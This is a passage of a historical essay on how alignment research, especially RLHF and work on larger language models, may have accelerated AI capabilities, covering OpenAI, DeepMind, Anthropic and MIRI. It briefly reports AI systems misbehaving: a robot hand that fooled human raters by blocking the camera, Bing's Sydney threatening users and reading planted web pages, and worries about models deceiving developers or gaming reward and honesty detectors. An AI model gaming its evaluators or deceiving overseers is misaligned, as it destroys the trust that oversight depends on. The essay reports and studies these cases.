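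The evidence about these decisions is thin. Ngo joined OpenAI only after it had built GPT-3, so he relies on what other people have told him and on the books by Hao and Mallaby. The sources disagree about Christiano's position. Mallaby lists him with Amodei and Irving as a supporter of aggressive scaling, but Christiano told Ngo that he had not supported the scale-up of GPT-2, and Ngo understands that he opposed it inside the company. That account seems to rest mostly on Christiano's own recollection. It fits his essay, which argued that alignment research could proceed without anything developers would learn by building AGI, but he had written the essay three years earlier and may have changed his mind.

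Christiano may have objected privately, but Ngo could find no criticism of OpenAI that Christiano published while working there. Ngo thinks people took Christiano's presence, and the success of his predictions, as evidence in favour of the company's strategy. Ngo adds that he and most other alignment researchers at OpenAI did no better.

Another of Ngo's charges concerned a paper on scaling laws that Amodei's team at OpenAI published before he left. Scaling laws describe how a language model's predictions improve as developers add computing power, data and parameters. The paper did much to persuade academic researchers that AGI was plausible. Ngo at first presented it as a result that Amodei had been unwilling to hold back. One commenter replied that the team had kept it private for about six months, and another had heard from a well-placed source that Amodei opposed publishing it. Ngo withdrew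 the claim, explaining that he had inferred Amodei's attitude from his position as team leader and senior author. He still found it odd that a paper would appear against its team leader's wishes, and it remains unclear what Amodei wanted.

### Irving's move to DeepMind

The argument for larger models soon reached a second company, DeepMind, where Ngo worked from 2018 to 2020. In *What just happened?* he remembers it paying little attention to language models. The few people there who thought seriously about AGI mostly believed it would need a body, even if only a simulated one. One team spent a while working on a huge virtual world called Gaia, where agents were meant to develop intelligence as animals had, by hunting and eating each other. Demis Hassabis, who ran the company, thought language was of limited value without a connection to the physical world.

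Irving disagreed when he arrived from OpenAI. He reproduced a paper he had written there, "Language Is Enough", which argued that language already records what people have learned from their own experience of the world. In Mallaby's account, he also knew that OpenAI had unreleased models more than ten times larger than GPT-2. He couldn't disclose this to his new colleagues, though he could urge them to do better. In 2020 he and Jack Rae began work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model.

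People at DeepMind defended this kind of work by saying that good safety research needed larger language models. Ngo also recalls the argument that language models were a safer route to AGI than agents trained by reinforcement learning, though not who first made it. Marks still agrees, and considers it lucky that today's systems describe roughly what they are thinking in words people can read. Ngo replies that anyone who feared reinforcement learning should have been reluctant to pioneer its use on language models, which alignment researchers at all three leading companies went on to do. This is some evidence that the argument was not their real reason, though it doesn't show that the argument was wrong.

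Irving's move also shows a risk that a single team can easily overlook when deciding whether it needs a larger model. Researchers who change employers take their reasons with them, so a case for building one large model can lead to several, built by companies that then compete. When Irving later left for a government institute, he wrote that technical safety work at AI companies both improves safety and speeds up AI. He had hoped the safety benefits would outweigh the acceleration, and he thought the arguments for this were correct in many cases, but he found them "uneasy to live in day to day".

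### What researchers learned from larger models

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, argued for aligning "narrowly superhuman" models, which may already have the ability to outperform most people at a particular task, such as giving medical advice, if their trainers could draw it out. Researchers would practise supervising a system that has more knowledge than its supervisor, a problem that gets worse as AI improves. They couldn't practise this on small models, which have too little knowledge.

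Anthropic, which Amodei and others founded after leaving OpenAI, took a broader view in its first paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) argued that anyone who can attack a problem directly needs a good excuse not to. Alignment researchers had one when there was no general-purpose AI to align, but they lost it once large language models arrived. The team shared the worry that aligning extremely capable systems would be a different sort of problem, but thought the best preparation was to align a system with current capabilities first. If researchers kept failing even at that, they would learn where the hardest difficulties lay and have a persuasive argument for more alignment research and more caution about scaling up.

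They trained seven language models, ranging from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and tried to turn them into assistants that were helpful, honest and harmless. Their simplest method was a prompt, which is text that the model reads before the user's question. Two members of the team wrote about 4,600 words of imaginary conversations with a polite and accurate assistant, 14 in total, and the models continued in the same manner. The team then wrote about 200 test questions and measured how often each model preferred the better of two answers. The prompt raised the scores, especially for larger models. This held even for harmlessness, although none of the 14 conversations showed the assistant refusing a harmful request.

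A long prompt takes up space every time the model runs, so Askell and colleagues also trained models to behave as if the prompt were there. They called this context distillation, and it minimizes

L(θ) = D_KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) )

Here C is the prompt, X is ordinary text, p₀ is the original model and p_θ is the model in training. D_KL measures how far the new model's predictions without the prompt differ from the original model's predictions with it. Fine-tuning a model on the text of the prompt has a different effect from distillation. For example, a model given the numbers from 1 to 63 in its prompt predicts 64 next, but a model fine-tuned on that list does not start by predicting 64. Distillation worked about as well as the prompt on many tests, though human raters chose the prompted model about 53 per cent of the time.

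Askell and colleagues also looked for an alignment tax, a loss of ability that comes with alignment. On two tests of programming, the prompt made small models clearly worse but improved the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. On a test of word prediction, it made models of every size slightly worse. They warned that stronger methods of alignment might still cause larger losses.

The rest of the paper compared ways to teach a model from examples of good and bad behaviour. The model can imitate the good examples, or it can learn to score better ones above worse ones. Scoring did much better than imitation when answers could be ranked by quality, as with summaries, but hardly better when they were simply right or wrong, as with programs that pass or fail their tests. The scoring models needed fewer examples if they first trained on public data such as Stack Exchange and Reddit.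 These results were useful for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses such scores as its reward.

Some of these results support the argument for studying larger models. A team with only small models would have concluded that the prompt makes models worse at programming, which was not true of large ones. Larger models also produced more toxic text without the prompt, and the prompt's effect on replies to toxic input became much stronger at around 12 billion parameters.

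The paper is weaker support for working at the frontier. Its largest model had 52 billion parameters, less than a third of GPT-3's 175 billion, and the improvement in programming had already appeared at 13 billion. In about 6,000 direct comparisons, paid raters' opinion of the models rose steadily up to 13 billion parameters and then barely changed. Askell and colleagues attributed this plateau to the raters, who had an incentive to hurry, and did not think the two largest models were equally capable. Even so, a team some way behind the leaders could apparently do this kind of research. A result at 52 billion parameters also leaves the same doubt about the next size up, so the argument for working at the frontier provides no stopping point.

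The team also made no effort to separate alignment from capabilities in its test questions, and larger models scored somewhat better even without the prompt. The questions about honesty partly measured whether a model knew the right answer. A prompt can also teach a model to sound honest without making it honest. The team's example was an assistant that implies it can book a flight when it can't. For this reason, they expected prompting to have serious limits, which is close to the worry behind MIRI's 2016 condition.

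Ngo has a harsher complaint. He writes that Anthropic was inventing an assistant to have something to align, rather than making an existing one safer, and that this assistant was the predecessor of Claude. This description seems fair, but the harm is less clear. GPT-3 was larger and already existed, so the paper did not advance the most capable model of its day. Still, it showed how to make such models more useful with few resources, and it came from a new company that was learning to build them.

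### Theory for systems that nobody designed

The disagreement between Christiano and MIRI had presented researchers with a choice between trying to align the messy systems that deep learning produces and developing principles from which someone might build a cleaner kind of AI. Ngo thinks this left out a third possibility, that developers might build AGI without understanding intelligence and other people who do understand it could then help to align the AGI. He now favours agent foundations for this purpose.

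Ngo traces the omission partly to the name. Christiano seems to have meant the alignment of prosaic AI, but "prosaic AI alignment" can also mean a prosaic way of aligning AI, as if neural networks only needed more engineering. Ngo also suspects that Christiano thought of building AGI and aligning it as separate steps, although in practice developers will apply alignment techniques throughout. Christiano's definition of prosaic AGI does not rule out using deep theory on it. But in his reply to MIRI, he addressed only the claim that people must understand intelligence before they build AGI, and did not consider that they might need the same understanding to align an AGI built without it.

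If Ngo is right, researchers could have taken deep learning seriously without helping to scale it up. But the norm would still have limited their work to some extent. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* argues that most research that helps people direct AI systems probably also helps them build more capable ones, and that a science of AI would probably make AI more powerful long before it solved alignment. Unlike the theorems of 2014, a theory good enough to align neural networks would probably interest the people who train them.

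## 2017 to 2023: learning from human feedback and the launch of ChatGPT

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has probably changed commercial AI more than any other piece of alignment research. Researchers at OpenAI who worried about AI risk did much to develop it, and the company used it in ChatGPT in November 2022. People who think alignment researchers have been careless about capabilities are likely to cite RLHF as their main example. Paul Christiano, who led much of the research, guesses that his own part in it brought powerful AI a few days closer. The dispute is partly about what RLHF adds to a language model.

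### How feedback trains a model

People often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to define a good answer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such judgements to train models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described how OpenAI's alignment team used RLHF to make InstructGPT, a set of assistants based on GPT-3.

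OpenAI began training InstructGPT with supervised fine-tuning, which uses no reinforcement learning. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to a sample of prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate those answers. A company could stop training after this step.

Next, the model produced several answers to the same prompt, and a contractor ranked them from best to worst. The team used these rankings to train a second network, the reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a score, r. The difference between two scores determines how likely a person is to prefer one answer to the other:

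P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If the reward model gives answer A a score of 1.5 and answer B a score of 0.5, it predicts a probability of about 73 per cent that a contractor will choose A. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same prediction, because only the difference matters. Training minimizes a loss of −log P, where P is the probability that the model gave to the contractor's choice. The loss is 0.31 if the contractor chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. Training raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the other's, and it changes them more if the contractor chose B. Each contractor ranked between four and nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs.

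In the last stage, the assistant answered new prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely. Nobody had to read these answers, so a limited number of human judgements could guide a great deal of training. However, the reward model is only an imitation of the contractors and may give high scores to strange text that they would dislike. The team therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the model that had learned by imitation:

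reward = r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y to prompt x, and π₀(y | x) is the same probability for the starting model. Suppose the answer has 100 tokens and training has made each of them twice as likely. The logarithm is then about 69, and with β at 0.02 the penalty is about 1.4 points. By the preference formula, an answer with a lead of 1.4 points would win about 80 per cent of comparisons, so the model should drift this far only for an answer that seems clearly better. Ouyang and colleagues got the best results with β at around 0.01 to 0.02, and poor results at 0 and at 2.

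### Why alignment researchers wanted it

Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, explained why he had worked on RLHF from 2017 to 2020. He thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was to have people judge a system's actions by how much they expected to like the consequences, and to train the system on those judgements. He also expected simple versions to have problems, because people might not be able to predict the consequences, and because a system might behave well in training and then do harm too quickly for anyone to correct it.

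He was interested in remedies from scalable oversight, a set of methods for supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily check. In his own proposal, iterated amplification, a person answers a hard question with several AI assistants working on parts of it, and a new model learns from the result. Geoffrey Irving proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue and a person decides which is right. Jan Leike proposed recursive reward modelling, in which people use AI systems they have already trained to help evaluate the next one.

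All of these methods train a model on judgements that are expensive to collect. Before 2017, most of the machine-learning researchers Christiano talked to, and many alignment researchers, thought this was impractical for mundane reasons, such as the human effort required, so they had little interest in the deeper problems. He hoped that once the basic method worked, others would start working on fixes for it.

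In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo doubts that this plan influenced the engineering much. Christiano's theoretical case for iterated amplification relied heavily on the idea that imitating people is safe, but the papers added reinforcement learning because it performed better. Ngo sees very little in them that a far-sighted person trying to maximize capabilities would have done differently. Someone who wanted scalable oversight and someone who wanted a product could both have reason to start with RLHF, so this doesn't show that the researchers were insincere. But it means the case for the research depends on what came afterwards.

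### From robots to web search

Christiano considered starting with feedback from a program instead of a person, which would have been enough to show that a system could learn from a practical number of judgements. Dario Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him that using real people would be more convincing. In 2017 Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and had them choose the clip that looked closer to what they wanted. The system learned from these choices without access to the game's score or the usual reward for the robot's task.

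With about 700 comparisons, the simulated robots did nearly as well as they did when trained on the true reward. The system also trained on seven Atari games, with about 5,500 comparisons each, and learned some well but fell short of ordinary training on others. The researchers used about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time, to teach a one-legged robot to do backflips, a task for which nobody had written a reward.

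OpenAI also reported a failure. A simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball instead learned to place itself between the ball and the camera, which made the people watching think it had grasped the ball. Scalable oversight is meant to prevent failures of this kind.

Applying human feedback to language took longer. Alec Radford helped Christiano build a small prototype in mid-2017, but it didn't look promising enough to scale up. Christiano had hoped to finish a language version in the first half of 2018. Irving, who was more convinced that language models were important, started a larger team that year, which finished its first project in 2019. Christiano took over the team when Irving left for DeepMind.

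In 2020 Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues on that team trained models to summarize Reddit posts. In 61 per cent of comparisons, people preferred the summaries of a feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those the posters had written. For a model about ten times larger, trained only by imitation, the figure was 43 per cent. As the team optimized more strongly against the reward model, people liked the summaries more at first and then less, even though the reward model's scores kept rising.

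Christiano thought this work had made the method seem ready for production, and some of the team began applying it to products. Ryan Lowe eventually led that effort, which became a separate team and produced InstructGPT. Others worked on a task closer to the original plan, summarizing whole books, where people needed help from AI systems to judge the summaries. Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021 to return to theory, and Leike took over.

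By then John Schulman, an OpenAI researcher who worked mainly on reinforcement learning, was leading work on WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that could search the web and cite what it found. Ngo remembers him presenting it as an alignment project, on the grounds that models would be more honest if they could look things up. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined him. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues reported in 2021 that people preferred its answers 56 per cent of the time to those of human demonstrators using the same browser, and 69 per cent of the time to the most popular Reddit answers. Their best version learned by imitation, without reinforcement learning. It wrote up to 64 answers to each question and gave the one that a reward model scored highest.

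DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow followed in September 2022. Irving led its development, and Glaese and colleagues described it. They gave Sparrow 23 rules, such as not pretending to be human, and asked people to choose between its answers and to try to make it break the rules. It broke a rule in 8 per cent of the conversations in which people tried to make it do so. When it gave a factual answer with evidence from a web search, people judged the answer plausible and supported by the evidence 78 per cent of the time. The rules connect the work to safety more clearly than a general instruction to be helpful would, but DeepMind also learned how to make a chatbot from the project.

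### What InstructGPT could do

With InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues tested the method on requests from users of OpenAI's online service, such as brainstorming, rewriting and writing stories. Contractors compared the answers of different models. They preferred InstructGPT with 175 billion parameters to plain GPT-3 of the same size in 85 per cent of comparisons, and in 71 per cent when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good answers. They preferred even the InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to plain GPT-3 with 175 billion.

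Reinforcement learning for the largest model used less than 2 per cent of the computing power that had gone into training GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that RLHF did more to make models helpful to their customers than a hundredfold increase in size, so they thought aligning existing models was, for the time being, more cost-effective than training larger ones. Someone who fears larger models may welcome this conclusion, but any AI company could also learn from it how to make a much better product for very little money.

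InstructGPT improved on some standard tests and got worse on others. Reinforcement learning alone lowered the models' scores on several tests, but mixing in some ordinary next-token prediction recovered most of the losses. With this mix, the largest model rose from 78 to 81 per cent on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of how everyday scenes continue, with no examples in the prompt. Its score fell from 28 to 15 on DROP, which requires reasoning about numbers in a passage. These results fit Christiano's view that RLHF mainly makes AI more useful and does little for the abilities that make it dangerous.

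The gains in safety were uneven. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up in 21 per cent of cases, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. It produced about 25 per cent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language, and about the same number when it didn't. When the prompt asked for offensive language, InstructGPT produced more than GPT-3 because it was better at following instructions. Bias did not improve. The researchers had told contractors to prioritise helpfulness during training, and acknowledged that the models would usually follow an instruction even if it could lead to harm.

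The contractors' preferences were also an imperfect guide to truth. On a test of common misconceptions, the small model they preferred to GPT-3 gave slightly fewer truthful and informative answers than a GPT-3 model of the same size. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball straight at a pumpkin, the largest model answered that there were too many unknown factors to predict the result accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that it hedged so much because they had told contractors to reward humility, and the reward model had learned to do the same.

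### Did RLHF bring ChatGPT sooner?

ChatGPT was built directly on this research. Ngo understands that it used much of WebGPT's code, along with ideas and techniques from InstructGPT. A researcher who was on the team around that time described it to him as "WebGPT minus the Web", since WebGPT already had the question-and-answer format and the training on feedback. But OpenAI might still have built a successful chatbot without RLHF, or developed the method a little later for commercial reasons.

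Christiano thought that imitation worked nearly as well as RLHF and that other tricks could fix many of the obvious problems. He thought ChatGPT succeeded because it held a conversation with ordinary users, where earlier models had been tools for developers, because it was much easier to try, and because most people hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He thought the effect would have been very similar if OpenAI had used supervised training on good dialogues instead.

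In the discussion under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said he was very confused by this, because he saw RLHF as the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT and attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to it. He argued that good dialogues for the model to imitate would have been much harder to produce and would have given OpenAI less control over what the chatbot said, including on controversial subjects. He considered this lack of control the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. Christiano answered that OpenAI had surely used written examples too, and that the main problem with earlier chatbots was that their underlying models were far weaker. He agreed that imitation alone is worse, so they disagreed about how much worse.

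Ngo sides with Habryka. He quotes OpenAI's announcement that contractors preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, and adds in brackets that this GPT-3 had undergone supervised fine-tuning. If it had, the result would be strong evidence against Christiano's view, because a small model trained on feedback would have beaten an imitation-trained model more than 100 times its size.

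The bracket appears to be a mistake. Ouyang and colleagues report that the small model beat GPT-3, with or without examples in its prompt, but not that it beat the large supervised model. That model is in the chart Ngo cites because it was the baseline against which they measured every model's win rate. The comparison with prompted GPT-3 is slightly relevant, since prompting is one of the simpler alternatives to RLHF, but Christiano was talking about supervised training.

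Other results support Ngo better. Ouyang and colleagues found that, at every model size, plain GPT-3 did worst, then prompted GPT-3, then the supervised model, and the RLHF model did best. The largest InstructGPT beat the supervised model of the same size about 73 per cent of the time. That is hard to reconcile with its 71 per cent win rate against prompted GPT-3, which should have been easier to beat, though the margins of error overlap. The 2020 summarization experiment comes closest to what Ngo wanted to show, because a small model trained on feedback did better than a supervised model ten times its size.

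So contractors judged RLHF to be much better than imitation. Beth Barnes, who runs METR, suggested to Ngo that the InstructGPT result probably overstates the benefit, because the model was trained on the preferences of the people who judged it. Ouyang and colleagues partly tested for this by bringing in contractors who had produced none of the training data, and these contractors preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. InstructGPT also learned from both the contractors' written answers and rankings for about 33,000 prompts, while its supervised rival had only the written answers. A company without RLHF might have spent the extra effort on writing more examples.

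These experiments also don't measure what made people sign up for ChatGPT. OpenAI's public models seem to offer a closer comparison. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate model outputs that people had rated highly, and trained text-davinci-003 with full RLHF. Christiano had seen side-by-side tests suggesting a real but modest difference. One commenter had found the older model unimpressive in conversation and thought ChatGPT clearly better on the day it came out. Others noted that the newer model may also have had different data, and that imitating highly rated outputs is arguably a form of RLHF. If it is, text-davinci-002 also depended on the idea behind RLHF.

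Habryka and Ngo also pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which was based on an OpenAI model and released in February 2023. Under the name Sydney, it insulted and threatened some of its users. Ngo said that Microsoft had not trained it with RLHF, and took its behaviour as a sign of how much RLHF mattered to ChatGPT. Habryka called Sydney economically unviable and expected that Microsoft would have to fix it with RLHF. But he based his account of Sydney's training on a guess by Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, and said his argument held only if the guess was right.

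Even if it was, Sydney is a poor test of supervised training. Another commenter pointed out that it often repeated itself, unlike text-davinci-002 or an early version of Google's LaMDA, neither of which was trained with RLHF. That suggests Microsoft had trained it badly. Sydney could also search the web, and users planted pages for it to find. Gwern himself noted that Christiano's comparison had left this out.

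A company releasing a chatbot may care less about its typical answers than about its worst ones, because the worst ones attract press coverage. One commenter guessed that RLHF improves good answers only modestly but does more to prevent bad ones. If that is right, contractors' average preferences could understate RLHF's commercial value, and a ChatGPT trained only with supervised learning might have impressed people just as much but caused OpenAI more trouble. DeepMind's experience with its chatbot Sparrow also suggests that RLHF is valuable in a product. Demis Hassabis said he had expected reinforcement learning to be too easy an approach to work, but that without it the raw networks were "not that compelling to talk to".

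### Would others have developed it anyway?

Christiano was confident that someone would have developed RLHF sooner or later. He thought that Schulman's team had built ChatGPT, and that Schulman, who liked reinforcement learning and wanted to make useful things, would have done this or something equally good. Habryka replied that Schulman also cared about safety, and might have stayed away if Christiano had warned him that RLHF was removing an obstacle to commercial use. Habryka also asked why nobody else had done it in the year and a half between GPT-3 and ChatGPT (the gap was closer to two and a half years). The only other company he knew of with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI staff.

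He had overlooked Sparrow, but Irving had brought the idea to DeepMind from OpenAI, so Sparrow is hardly an independent discovery. Habryka said he would have been more impressed by teams with no connection to Christiano, and there is some evidence that such teams existed. Ouyang and colleagues list earlier work by other researchers who used human feedback as a reward in dialogue systems, translation and story writing. Somebody would therefore probably have applied the idea to large language models, especially once the models became valuable, though perhaps not by 2022.

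Another commenter thought the argument undermined the case for the research, because if other people would have done it anyway, alignment researchers gained nothing by doing it themselves. Christiano answered that doing things sooner and in a different way matters, and that most of science and engineering has only this kind of effect. But if doing the research sooner brings its benefits forward, it must bring its costs forward too, and a fair estimate has to include both.

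Ngo expects that the ChatGPT team justified the launch by reasoning that someone else would do it if they didn't. He objects that the people most likely to do it were also researchers who claimed to be motivated by alignment, and they could say the same about OpenAI. Each group might have been right about its own effect, but if they had all followed the same norm, they could have delayed chatbots by more than any of them could alone, and Ngo calls this a colossal failure of coordination.

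RLHF therefore probably led to a usable chatbot sooner. Without it, a delay of some months seems quite possible, but a delay of several years is hard to believe, because OpenAI had written examples, a strong model and a great deal to gain.

### How much ChatGPT sped up the field

ChatGPT had about 100 million monthly users by January 2023, two months after its release, according to a UBS study that Reuters reported. UBS analysts could not recall a consumer internet application that had grown faster. Habryka estimated that the launch was equivalent to around $10 billion of additional investment in AI capabilities, mainly because it set off a race between Google and Microsoft.

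Christiano at first found this totally unreasonable, partly because many other things had also influenced investment, including GPT-3, the existence of OpenAI and Google's early decisions. Habryka turned out to be counting investment very broadly, at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, and Christiano agreed that ChatGPT might have increased such a total by 2 to 5 per cent. Christiano guessed that the release had brought AGI one to four weeks nearer. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought the extra money would go more directly towards AGI than most AI investment and saw some chance of a much larger effect on the race.

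Christiano also thought that if ChatGPT hadn't gotten people's attention, the release of GPT-4 probably would have. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, about 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If he is right, ChatGPT brought the attention and money forward by about 15 weeks, and it would be surprising if it brought AGI forward by more than that. Habryka's highest estimate is also about 15 weeks, which could be right only if AGI moved forward by nearly as much as the attention and money did, or if ChatGPT caused some lasting change that GPT-4 alone would not have. A race between Google and Microsoft could be such a change. Habryka worried more about this race than about AGI arriving some weeks sooner, because he thought the two companies were less careful than the existing AGI companies and that their rivalry would make regulation harder.

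Another commenter expected the opposite, because large companies often favour rules that hurt smaller competitors, and a public alarmed by sudden progress might demand regulation. Christiano also thought it might be good for people to notice AI progress earlier.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, agreed with Habryka about the cause. In a separate exchange with Christiano, he wrote that an alignment team's work on InstructGPT had been instrumental in ChatGPT arriving far earlier than it otherwise would have. He said that, as a result, Google was becoming more competitive and billions were flowing into efforts to build AGI. Hendrycks concluded that safety researchers should aim for measurably small side effects on general capabilities, a proposal he developed further elsewhere.

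Christiano told him he was blaming the wrong step. Anthropic had kept a very similar assistant private, so the publicity came from OpenAI's decision to release ChatGPT free to everyone. Christiano thought people should object to companies that deliberately create hype. The distinction is reasonable, but it should only partly reassure a researcher at a company that sells AI. The people who developed RLHF could not decide what OpenAI would release, but they could have foreseen that it would want to release something.

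Christiano also expected safety research in general to have little effect on the pace of AI progress. If a tenth of AI researchers worked on safety and ignored side effects, he thought they would speed up progress by less than 1 per cent, because they would not be trying to and because research also depends on computing power. RLHF shows how estimating from averages can mislead. A few projects may account for most of the effect, and RLHF could be used directly in a product.

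Investment in AI has since grown far beyond $10 billion. In *What just happened?*, Ngo reports that it accounted for 39 per cent of the growth of the American economy in the first nine months of 2025. He considers the launch of ChatGPT one of the most accelerating events in the history of AI. The growth in investment shows how much was at stake, but not how much of it would have come a few months later without ChatGPT.

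### What safety gained

Christiano thought the benefits outweighed the drawbacks. He thought it would be hard to make progress on difficult alignment problems before solving the easy ones. He expected few people to listen to a warning that RLHF would eventually fail if nobody had tried it and models were still failing in more ordinary ways. With working systems, researchers could find out which of the predicted problems were real and learn how to put an idea into practice. Without such work, he feared that the field would avoid anything that makes AI useful, and perhaps all engineering, and would be unprepared when it needed to apply a solution.

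He compared avoiding such work to lobbying against improvements to the tax code in the hope that more painful taxes would turn the public against taxation. Such lobbying might reduce taxes, but it would be a strange way to reduce the harm they do. He also thought that progress would later catch up, erasing much of any delay.

If 300 people were working on alignment when AGI arrived, losing one to four weeks would mean losing roughly 6 to 23 researcher-years of work. Losing 8 to 16 weeks would mean losing roughly 46 to 92, and on Habryka's view at least half of that would be due to RLHF. A larger field would lose proportionally more. Teams at three companies spent years on RLHF and later researchers built on their work, so the benefit could well be larger than the lower figures. Whether it was larger than the higher figures depends on how much of the work is relevant to aligning much stronger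 systems.

Christiano gave the strongest evidence against the early start. He had expected debate and similar methods to start working in interesting ways with one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, but he was off by about two orders of magnitude in model size. Most of the follow-up work went poorly with GPT-3 and seemed to start working only with later models. He conceded that alignment researchers could therefore have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on approaches that work at a smaller scale. He found this the most convincing argument that the research had achieved little, though he did not think the work had done much harm.

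Ngo writes that, to a first approximation, the next step after RLHF never came. He knows of only two attempts at more principled research on scalable oversight at OpenAI, and neither went very far. Anthropic used AI systems for more and more of the judging, starting with a method in which an AI model compares answers using a list of written principles. Ngo sees this as giving up on finding principled ways for people to check what AI systems do, though it could also be seen as a form of scalable oversight, since it reduces the need for human judges. He doubts that Anthropic can reliably track whether its current models are deceiving it.

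Some critics think RLHF made the problem worse by hiding it. A model that learns to avoid answers that look bad may still give ones with flaws people don't notice, and its developers may stop looking for a deeper solution. Christiano replied that researchers can still train models without RLHF to study them, and that developers would otherwise have covered up the same problems with cruder methods. He thought it unreasonably optimistic to expect superficial problems to force people to find deep fixes.

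A related worry is that training for approval is riskier than training by imitation. One commenter imagined two models that give identical answers, one trained to satisfy a detector that looks inside the network for signs of honesty, and the other trained to copy the first one's answers. The detector should score the first model as more honest because that model was trained to satisfy it. Christiano was also concerned that a model might learn to pursue high reward in ways that people would not want. Still, he thought that a model trained with RLHF was probably no more dangerous than an equally useful one trained by imitation, and that the question was complicated enough to need experiments.

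Christiano wanted researchers who improved RLHF to show that their work addressed an important failure, such as a model failing to give its users information it has. He did not claim that every improvement to RLHF was alignment research, or even good on balance. He also thought critics had a weaker case against RLHF than against safety researchers' help in training large language models. If safety researchers had sped up AI, he wrote, they had done so mainly through that help, above all with GPT-3, where some of them had aimed for a big advance in capabilities.

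## 2018 to 2023: keeping research results private

OpenAI's alignment researchers published their work on human feedback as they went along, so other companies could learn from it. MIRI, by contrast, announced in November 2018 that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that it would keep most new results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected some specific benefit to safety from releasing them.

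The policy accompanied a change in MIRI's research. In 2017, MIRI continued to work on the theoretical problems in its 2014 agenda but also began looking for an alternative to gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a neural network's weights during training. It wanted an equally general method that produced systems people could understand and aim at chosen goals. Staff wrote software to test their ideas, much of it in the programming language Haskell, and MIRI now wanted engineers as well as mathematicians.

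MIRI was not trying to beat ordinary machine learning on speed or efficiency. Nate Soares, its executive director, wrote that the new algorithms would not be classifying images any time soon. But a general optimization method is more directly useful for building AI than a theorem about cooperating programs. MIRI adopted its strictest publication rule after it had started writing software, which complicates the claim that the norm came from agent foundations, though Soares described the new work as continuous with the old.

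### What MIRI meant by deconfusion

Soares explained both the research and the secrecy through an idea he called deconfusion, becoming able to think about a subject "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". As an example, he said that at ten he was confused about what happens if you subtract infinity from both sides of an equation, as were the best mathematicians of 1700. At 20 he could think about infinity clearly because he had learned concepts that Georg Cantor and others developed after 1700. He thought people were still similarly confused about AI. He couldn't explain precisely what it means to aim a powerful optimizer at a goal, and he suspected that nobody had concepts good enough to aim one safely.

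One of MIRI's own examples was logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Someone who hasn't calculated the billionth digit of pi might reasonably give a one in ten chance that it is 7. Standard probability theory doesn't allow this, because it treats the digit as already settled by the rules of arithmetic. Soares was excited by logical induction because a few years earlier nobody could have written down any theory of how to assign such probabilities, but he didn't expect machine-learning researchers to use it. Anna Salamon, a member of MIRI's board, recalled that MIRI had still "tried paranoidly" to make sure it wasn't dangerous before releasing it.

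### The reasons for secrecy

The simplest reason was haste, because the speed of recent progress in machine learning had alarmed many of MIRI's staff.

Soares also thought that early work was of little use to other people. Michael Faraday recorded his discoveries about electromagnetism in hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams, which James Clerk Maxwell later condensed into a few equations. Soares thought that MIRI's research was at best like Faraday's notes, and that most scientists could wait for the equations. He often met people who had read MIRI's papers but deeply misunderstood why it had done the research, so he doubted that they were getting much from the papers.

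A third reason was that explaining unfinished ideas takes time and attention. Researchers who expect an audience keep translating their thoughts into terms that other people already use and defending intuitions they can't yet justify. Soares noted that many start-up founders find it easier to concentrate when they work in secret, though he did not consider this a major benefit on its own.

The fourth reason was that MIRI's results might help capabilities research. Soares compared insights about alignment to two pieces of mathematics. Interval arithmetic calculates with a lower and an upper bound instead of a single number, so a programmer knows how large the rounding error can be. It doesn't make calculations faster, and Soares thought that if alignment insights turned out to be like this, MIRI should spread them as widely as possible. Probability theory can't recognize a cat in a picture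 by itself, but it was central to the discovery of the machine-learning methods that can. Insights of that kind might open new paths to AGI, perhaps five or ten years later, and Soares saw no way to tell in advance which kind MIRI would find.

He conceded that this mattered less if AGI was near. If deep learning was about to produce it, MIRI's ideas would have no time to influence capabilities, and they would do good mainly by applying directly to deep-learning systems. But MIRI's staff disagreed about how long was left, and he didn't want a policy that was safe only if AGI was near. Keeping results private therefore offered the most protection if AGI still needed new ideas, and the least if, as Paul Christiano thought possible, known methods were enough to build it.

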